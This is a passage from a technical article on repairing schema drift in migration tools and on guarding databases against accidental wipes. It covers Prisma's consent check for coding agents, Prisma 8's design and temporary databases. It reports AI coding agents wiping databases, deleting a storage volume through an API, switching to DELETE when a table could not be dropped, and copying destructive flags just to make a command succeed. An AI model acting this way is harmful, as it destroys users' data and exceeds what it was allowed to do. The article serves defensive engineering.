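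Django's equivalent of baselining is `--fake-initial`, which skips an app's first migration if all the tables it would create already exist. Django warns that this checks only table names. Django 1.7 skipped such migrations automatically, but Meyer pointed out in *Migrate auto-fake behavior is not safe* that nothing verified the columns, and since version 1.8 users have had to request it. A `customer` table missing an `email` column that the migration defines would still pass the check, so anyone using the option has to compare the columns first.

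Rails has no built-in command for marking a migration, but a developer can add its version number to the history table:

```sql
INSERT INTO schema_migrations (version) VALUES ('20261007120000');
```

GitLab, a code-hosting company whose product runs on Rails, has marked a migration as complete by hand in production. The plan in *Manually mark migration as complete to fix deploy* was for an engineer to log in, confirm that the server was the main database, insert one version number and retry the deployment. GitLab has since made this an official feature. *Database migrations API* tells administrators to use it only after determining that a migration is safe to skip.

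Rails developers can also let the migration run everywhere by adding `if_not_exists: true` to `add_column`. RubyDoc.info's *Method*, a reference page for `add_column`, says this avoids duplicate column errors. Like the SQL version, it doesn't check that the existing column has the right type.

In Drizzle, `drizzle-kit pull` writes a schema file from the live database. From version 1.0.0-beta.2, adding `--init` also marks that schema as an applied migration, which creates a baseline. One page of Drizzle's documentation mistakenly gives the command as `drizzle-kit push --init`, and `push` is the command that alters the database. Another version of the page has the right one:

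```bash
npx drizzle-kit pull --init
```

The shop already has a migration history, so it would need to mark a single migration as applied, and Drizzle's pages on `pull` don't describe a way to do that. The translation software company Lokalise publishes an add-on with a `mark-migrations-applied` command, but it marks every migration file in the folder, so it would work for the shop only if 003 were the one pending migration. Lokalise recommends running `drizzle-kit migrate` afterwards, which should do nothing.

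### A live change to undo

If the shop decides that `phone` should go, the history is already right and the live table has to change. The developer first makes sure that no running code uses the column and exports its contents with the customers' ids. Then she runs:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customer DROP COLUMN phone;
```

By default, PostgreSQL won't drop a column that a view depends on, which gives the developer a chance to find out who uses the view. But according to Django's *Migration Operations*, removing a field on PostgreSQL includes the `CASCADE` option, which also drops dependent views.

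For a more complicated difference, Prisma can write the SQL. Its guide uses this method to recover from a migration that failed halfway, but it works for drift as well:

```bash
npx prisma migrate diff --script --config prisma.config.prod.ts \
  --from-config-datasource --to-migrations prisma/migrations > undo.sql
npx prisma db execute --file undo.sql --config prisma.config.prod.ts
```

The first command writes a file of statements that would return production to the schema the migrations describe. The developer should read the file before running the second command, since the statements may drop more than `phone`. The second command doesn't change the history table, which is correct here because no migration includes `phone`.

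The first command replays migrations, so it also wipes the shadow database listed in the same configuration file. That database must be an empty one she has just created for this purpose. For one stray column, writing the `ALTER TABLE` statement by hand avoids the risk.

### An edited migration file

The usual repair is to restore the original file from version control and put the intended change in a new migration. If someone had edited 002 to limit `email` to 255 characters, the shop would restore 002 and write:

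```sql
ALTER TABLE customer ALTER COLUMN email TYPE varchar(255);
```

This also works on a database that ran the edited version, where the limit already exists. On PostgreSQL, it fails rather than truncating an existing email address that is too long.

If the restored file's SHA-256 checksum matches the one in Prisma's history table, it is the file that ran. On many systems, `shasum -a 256 migration.sql` computes this checksum.

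Larson describes the opposite approach for an edit that doesn't affect the schema, such as a comment. He replaces the stored checksum with the edited file's, so that Prisma accepts the edit and he can keep his test data. He calls this almost certainly a bad idea in production. If the edit did change the schema, as the 255-character limit would, replacing the checksum would remove the warning but not the difference between the file and the database.

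The Rails method of rolling back a migration before editing it can lose data. Rolling back migration 002 drops the `email` column and every address in it, so this method is only suitable if the addresses are disposable.

### A missing file after a branch switch

The developer who ran her `birthday` migration and then switched branches still has the migration file on the other branch. If she is about to merge that branch, she can copy the file over and keep working. If she has abandoned the feature, she should switch back, undo the migration and then return. Rails and Django can both undo a migration, but this deletes any birthdays she has entered.

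Prisma has no command for undoing a successful migration. To undo one that added a column and keep the rest of the data, a developer would have to drop the column by hand and delete the migration's row from `_prisma_migrations`. Doing only one of these creates a new mismatch between the schema and the migration history.

Django's `migrate --prune` deletes records of migrations whose files no longer exist. It's meant for cleaning up after a team has combined several migrations into one. In this case, it would delete the record but keep the `birthday` column, turning a missing file into drift that Django can't detect.

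### How a repair can make things worse

Marking a migration as applied changes only the history table. If the developer marks 003 on a staging database that never had a `phone` column, every later deployment there will skip it. Prisma's list of applied migrations will look complete, and nobody may notice the missing column until the application tries to save a phone number and gets an error.

Teams sometimes knowingly leave the migration history wrong. GitLab's *Corrective action* describes marking a migration as completed "even though it was failing", because it was blocking later deployments. In the earlier case, GitLab left the stuck migration for a later change. That can be sensible during an outage, but someone then has to remember the error in the history.

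Marking a migration as applied has a risk even when the mark is correct. Once the history table lists 003, Rails and Django can undo it like any other applied migration. Running `bin/rails db:rollback` in production would drop the `phone` column and all its numbers, even though 003 never created the column there.

### When a reset is still better

A reset is still the better choice for a development database that has leftover changes from several branches and holds only seed data. Before running one, the developer should confirm which server the command will reach, that nobody else uses the database, that no rows exist only there, and that the migrations and seed script still run. The reset must also be able to remove the cause of the drift, which it couldn't do for Vincent's `pg_cron` extension.

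A developer can test her migrations and seed script without deleting anything by creating a second, empty database, changing her connection string to its address, and running both there. If the application works, she has everything a reset would have given her, and she still has the old database in case she later needs something from it. If a migration fails halfway, only the new database is affected.

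An unexplained schema difference is never a reason to reset a production database. If the shop can't work out where a column came from, it can keep the column, record it in the migration history and continue deploying.

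## Which changes make an accidental wipe less likely?

These repairs work only if the rows still exist. To keep people and agents from deleting them by accident, toolmakers can require a person's approval for a reset or leave out the reset command. Teams can also work on disposable databases, where a reset does no harm. Prisma has tried all three, and it sells some of the services involved.

### Asking a person first

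In August 2025, Prisma 6.15 began checking whether a coding agent had started a reset. According to Prisma (2025), the check could recognise agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. If one of them runs `prisma migrate reset --force`, the command fails, whichever database it targets. Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database*, describes the error as instructions for the agent to stop, explain to the user what it was about to do and why the action is irreversible, and continue only with the user's explicit consent.

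At first, Prisma required consent for `--force-reset` but not for `db push --accept-data-loss`. Version 7.9.0 extended the check to that command and to more agents, including GitHub Copilot CLI and Devin, according to NewReleases' *yarn prisma 7.9.0*. The release also removed the reset tool from Prisma's MCP server.

The shadow database wipes happened through a different command, `migrate diff`, which the release notes for 6.15 and 7.9.0 don't mention. The AI Incident Database dates one of these wipes to 28 July 2026, eleven months after Prisma introduced the check. It lists Claude Code among the systems for that incident, and the check could recognise Claude Code from the start.

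The check doesn't apply to people, so it wouldn't have stopped Bila, who followed Prisma's suggestion on a production database. Consent is also little help if neither the agent nor the developer has noticed that `.env` contains the production address.

Users can also block commands before they reach the migration tool. yurukusa's add-on stops an agent from running `rails db:reset`, Laravel's `migrate:fresh`, Django's `flush`, `prisma migrate reset` and several others. It also blocks `DROP TABLE`, which Prisma's check can't do when an agent uses an ordinary SQL program. But its published list of blocked commands leaves out `migrate diff`, `drizzle-kit push --force` and Rails' `db:schema:load`, all of which can delete customer data. yurukusa considers loading production addresses from `.env` the root cause and recommends fixing that too.

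### How Prisma 8 changes a schema without a reset

Prisma 8 has neither a reset command nor a shadow database. Developers describe their tables in a file called the *contract*, and Prisma identifies each version of it by a hash of its contents. Every database contains a *marker* that records which contract version the database matches. Each migration lists the version it starts from and the version it produces.

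Suppose the shop has moved to Prisma 8 and wants to add `birthday`. Based on Prisma's *How migrations work*, the process would be:

1. The developer adds the field to the contract and runs `prisma contract emit`, which saves the new version in a form that the other commands can read.
2. She runs `prisma migration plan`. Prisma compares the new version with an earlier one and writes a migration that adds the column.
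3. She reads the SQL with `prisma migration show`.
4. She runs `prisma db migrate`. Prisma reads the marker in the database, finds the migrations that lead from that version to the new one, and runs them.

Planning in step 2 only reads files, so it doesn't need a shadow database.

Each step of a migration also comes with its own checks. Suppose someone adds `phone` to the production table by hand, and the team decides to keep it. A developer adds it to the contract as text and plans a migration. When `db migrate` reaches that step, the result depends on what is already in the database:

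| Live `customer` table | Is there a `phone` column of type text? | Is `phone` missing? | What Prisma does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No `phone` column | No | Yes | Adds the column, then repeats the first check |
| `phone` as text | Yes | Not checked | Skips the step |
| `phone` as `varchar(20)` | No | No | Stops before changing the column |

In the second case, the shop no longer has to manually mark the migration as applied. The check is stricter than `ADD COLUMN IF NOT EXISTS`, which would accept a column of the wrong type. In the third case, a developer has to correct the column's type and run the command again. The command deletes no rows in any of the three cases.

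After the last step, Prisma compares the database with the contract once more before it updates the marker. Some steps have no check of their own, so this comparison may catch mistakes that the earlier checks miss. Madden writes that Prisma 8 reports changes made outside its migrations and that its error messages never suggest dropping the database.

Teams with an existing database don't have to start with a drift report either. According to Prisma's *Overview*, `prisma contract infer` writes the existing tables into a contract, and `prisma db sign` then checks that the tables match the contract before adding the marker. At the shop, the contract would include an existing `phone` column from the start.

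### One question for each loss

During development, a team that doesn't want to write a migration for every experiment can use Prisma 8's `db update`, which changes a database directly to match the contract, as `db push` did. According to Prisma's *db update*, before changing anything, the command prompts the user about each table or column whose data would be lost.

This helps when a database still has changes from another branch. If the shop's developer has added `birthday` to her own database and then switches to a branch without it, Prisma 7 reports drift and suggests a reset. In Prisma 8, she can run `db update`, which prompts her to confirm before it deletes the birthdays. The rest of her test data stays.

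She can also answer in the command itself. If the new branch renames `name` to `fullName` as well, she could write:

```bash
npx prisma db update --no-interactive \
  --rename Customer.name:Customer.fullName \
  --delete Customer.birthday
```

This keeps the customers' names and deletes only the birthdays. If the update would also delete a `notes` column that a colleague has just added, the command fails because neither option covers that column, whereas `--accept-data-loss` would allow the deletion. The command also fails if one of the options no longer matches a question, so people will notice an outdated `--delete` in a script.

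Madden's July 2026 post describes an earlier design in which a single `-y` accepted every loss in the current plan. The documentation now requires a separate answer for each loss, and the general `--confirm` option doesn't count as one.

Prisma 8 is also less likely to delete tables it didn't create. `db update` leaves alone any PostgreSQL namespace that no contract has declared, so the shop would keep its `analytics` tables. If the shop had declared a `billing` namespace and then removed it from the contract, `--delete billing` would cover its models, but the user would have to answer separately for a table created there by hand. A handmade view or function in that namespace would stop the command until someone moved or dropped it.

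Prisma tells users not to run `db update` on a production database, because the change wouldn't appear in any migration. But the documentation page doesn't describe a check that would stop them.

### Are these mistakes no longer possible?

Madden claims that Prisma 8 removes the traps from the tool "so these mistakes aren't possible in the first place." That is true of two mistakes, running a reset command and using a production address for the shadow database, because Prisma 8 has neither feature. Without them, Bila's loss and all five shadow database wipes described earlier couldn't have happened in the same way.

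Other mistakes are still possible. When `db update` runs without a terminal and would delete something, it stops with an error that lists each unanswered question and the options to add. Suppose the shop's agent runs it on production to add `birthday`, but the contract doesn't include `phone`. The error will then list a `--delete` option for the `phone` column. An agent trying only to make the command succeed can copy that option and delete the column. Madden gives the same explanation for why agents used the older force flags.

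The damage would be much smaller, though. The shop would lose its phone numbers but keep its 40,000 customers. The command would also name what it would delete, so a person approving it would be more likely to notice the deletion than with `--force`. The risk is greater if the agent is using a different project's contract, because the error could then list most of the tables in the database, along with the options that delete them.

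The marker gives less protection against a wrong address than Madden suggests. He writes that a migration stops if `.env` or the connection string is wrong, because the database isn't at the version where the migration starts. This check should work if the address points to another project's database. But the shop's production database has the same migration history as the developer's own copy and may be only one migration behind. If she runs `db migrate` on Wednesday with the production address still in `.env`, Prisma can find a valid starting point and apply her unfinished migration to production.

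Adding a `birthday` column that way would do little harm. But suppose her migration drops the `email` column. Prisma prompted her to confirm the loss when she planned the migration, and she agreed because she was thinking of her test data. `db migrate` drops the column without prompting her again, then prints a warning.

Normally, a colleague would review that migration before it reached production. Prisma helps by marking such steps as destructive and showing a warning in `migration show`. But developers choose the label themselves for SQL they write by hand, so it isn't always reliable. Someone could label `DELETE FROM customer` as a data change, which is accurate but wouldn't trigger the warning.

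Anyone with the production password can also bypass Prisma, as Madden concedes. If an agent dropped the `customer` table using an ordinary SQL program, Prisma's next check would report the table missing. If the agent only deleted the rows, the schema would still match the contract, so the check would pass. Prisma 8 can be set to reject a `DELETE` with no condition, which would empty the table, but only when the query goes through Prisma.

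Removing the reset command may push some people towards riskier tools, because developers still sometimes need an empty database, for example to replace messy test data. They could delete the old database with PostgreSQL's `dropdb`, which doesn't ask for confirmation by default. `dropdb` fails while other users are connected, which might protect a busy production database, unless the user adds an option that disconnects them.

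### Who gets the protection?

Prisma 8 has been the version installed by default since August 2026, according to Prisma (2026). But existing projects don't change until someone upgrades them, and not everyone can. Prisma tells SQL Server users to stay on version 7 for now, and support for MySQL is at an early stage.

Prisma 8 is also still a release candidate. On 9 September, Madden estimated in *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?* (2026) that the final release was four to eight weeks away, but Releasebot's *Prisma Release Notes* (2026) lists another release candidate on 6 November, with seven changes that could break existing projects. Cautious teams have good reason to wait, and Madden promises another 12 months of fixes for version 7.

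Prisma recommends moving an application from version 7 to version 8 in parts, with both versions running side by side on the same database. Until the team uninstalls version 7, an agent can presumably still run `migrate reset`.

The wipes reported by azarapersi and bushmasterhtps suggest that old versions can remain in use for a long time. Version 7 still needs a shadow database, and the release notes for 7.9.0 list no new protection for it.

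In his September post, Madden replied to critics on Reddit who, by his summary, worried that Prisma 8 was practically a different product, that the company now had an incentive to favour its own hosting services, and that the new migrations kept developers further from the SQL. The last concern matters for safety, though none of the three is about deleted data. If `db migrate` runs destructive steps without asking, someone needs to be able to read those steps first.

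Madden, the lead developer of Prisma 8, agrees that it is a different product. He blames the old design, which had become so complex that the team couldn't keep up with bug reports. He also points out that every PostgreSQL migration includes the exact SQL statements in a file called `ops.json`, and that `migration show` prints them. This helps a team that reviews its migrations, but it doesn't help when an agent plans and applies one in the same session.

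On incentives, he promises that the database library will stay open source and that Prisma won't limit it to make the paid products look better, but he admits that "Our priorities will be biased toward our financial incentives". One planned safety feature, the Prisma Migration Runner, fits that description because Prisma has announced it only for customers of its own hosted database. The runner would apply migrations remotely, so neither developers nor their agents would need the production password. It would make a backup first, and could also test a migration on a copy of the production database.

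### Giving each task its own database

A team can also keep the reset command but make sure it only reaches disposable databases. Prisma's `npx create-db` creates a temporary PostgreSQL database on the company's servers within seconds and doesn't require an account. Sundarani recommends that agents create one whenever a task needs a database, instead of using whatever address they find in `.env`. Teams can put this rule in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read.

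At the shop, an agent could build the tables in such a database, add `birthday`, run the tests and reset everything as often as needed. Prisma's consent check would still interrupt each reset, because it applies to every database. Sundarani wants the agent to pass the request for consent on to the user even then, but users can easily approve frequent prompts out of habit.

Prisma's pages give different lifetimes for a temporary database. Sundarani gives 72 hours, while Prisma's documentation gives 24 hours unless someone claims the database with an account. A developer who enters test orders by hand and relies on the longer figure could lose them after a day.

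The database can also run on the developer's own machine. With Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, one command starts a temporary PostgreSQL server:

```bash
docker run --rm -e POSTGRES_PASSWORD=local \
  -p 127.0.0.1:5433:5432 postgres:17
```

The `--rm` option deletes the container and its data when the server stops. NewReleases' *npm prisma 6.8.0* describes `prisma dev`, which starts a local database without Docker. A local database works offline and its address is easy to recognise, but every developer has to install the software and give it memory and disk space.

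Neither kind of temporary database helps if a command uses a different address. If the agent sets the temporary address in one terminal and then opens another, Prisma may go back to the address in `.env` there, so that file shouldn't contain the production address. Running the agent and its database in containers with no network route to production is safer, because the agent then can't connect to production even if it finds a password elsewhere.

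Temporary databases can also hide problems, as can any database built from nothing. The shop's agent wouldn't discover the `phone` column, and adding a required column to an empty table would cause no error. Sundarani therefore tells teams to have a person review the SQL with the production data in mind.

### Testing on a copy of the real data

A *database branch* can solve both problems. It is a separate copy of a database that a developer can change without affecting the original. Some hosting services store only the differences from the original, so they can branch a large database quickly and with little extra storage. A branch of the shop's production database would contain the `phone` column and all 40,000 rows. The agent would discover the drift on the branch, and adding the required column would fail there before it was tried in production.

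A database branch copied from production contains real customers' details, so the team has to decide whether an agent and the company that runs it may see them. Masking names and phone numbers reduces the privacy risk but takes work. A branch is also harder to recognize as disposable than a local database, because its address may differ from production's by only a few characters.

A "branch" doesn't always include a copy of the data. Prisma's hosting service creates a separate app and database for each branch of the code, but Prisma doesn't promise in its release notes that the database contains production's rows. Prisma deletes these databases after 48 hours without new code, unless the user pins them. Each database counts towards the customer's plan limit until it is deleted.

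A reset on a branch doesn't affect the production database, but the migration file eventually has to run there. If the agent decides that `phone` is a leftover and writes a migration that drops it, the tests may pass on the branch, and the deployment will then delete the real phone numbers. The production database may also have changed since the team made the branch. So a person still has to read the migration, and the deployment system, rather than the developer's laptop, should hold the password needed to run it.

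Restricted database accounts and backups limit the damage if something reaches production. On PostgreSQL, an ordinary account can't drop a table unless it owns the table or its namespace, so an agent that only needs to read data can have an account that can't reset anything. Giving it permission to delete rows would undo much of this protection, since some agents in Kaya and colleagues' tests used `DELETE` when they couldn't drop a table. Permission to update rows is risky too, because one statement could overwrite every phone number. Backups have to be stored where the same credentials can't delete them, unlike PocketOS's, and someone should regularly test that they work. With nightly backups, the shop could still lose almost a day of orders. Point-in-time recovery reduces that loss by restoring a database to a chosen moment. According to Prisma's documentation, its hosted database didn't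 yet have this feature but would get it in November 2026.

### Which losses would each change have prevented?

Prisma's announcements of the consent check and of Prisma 8 don't include any count of wiped databases before or after the changes. The approaches can still be compared on individual losses. The last column assumes that the person, agent or automated job had no credentials for production:

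| Loss | Consent check in Prisma 7.9.0 | Prisma 8 | Only disposable databases within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bila's `migrate reset` | No, because a person ran it | Prevented | Prevented |
| Wisp's `migrate diff` | No, because the check doesn't cover that command | Prevented | Prevented |
| The forced reset reported by The Daily Perspective (unverified) | Probably prevented, if the user had refused | Prevented | Prevented |
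| GitHub's test run | No, because no agent or Prisma command was involved | No | Prevented |
| PocketOS's deleted storage volume | No, because the agent used Railway's API | No | Prevented |

Blocking access to production would have prevented all five wipes and works with any migration tool. But it depends on nobody making a mistake with credentials, such as forgetting the file in one of Wisp's accounts. Prisma 8 would have prevented the Wisp wipe even with the file still there.
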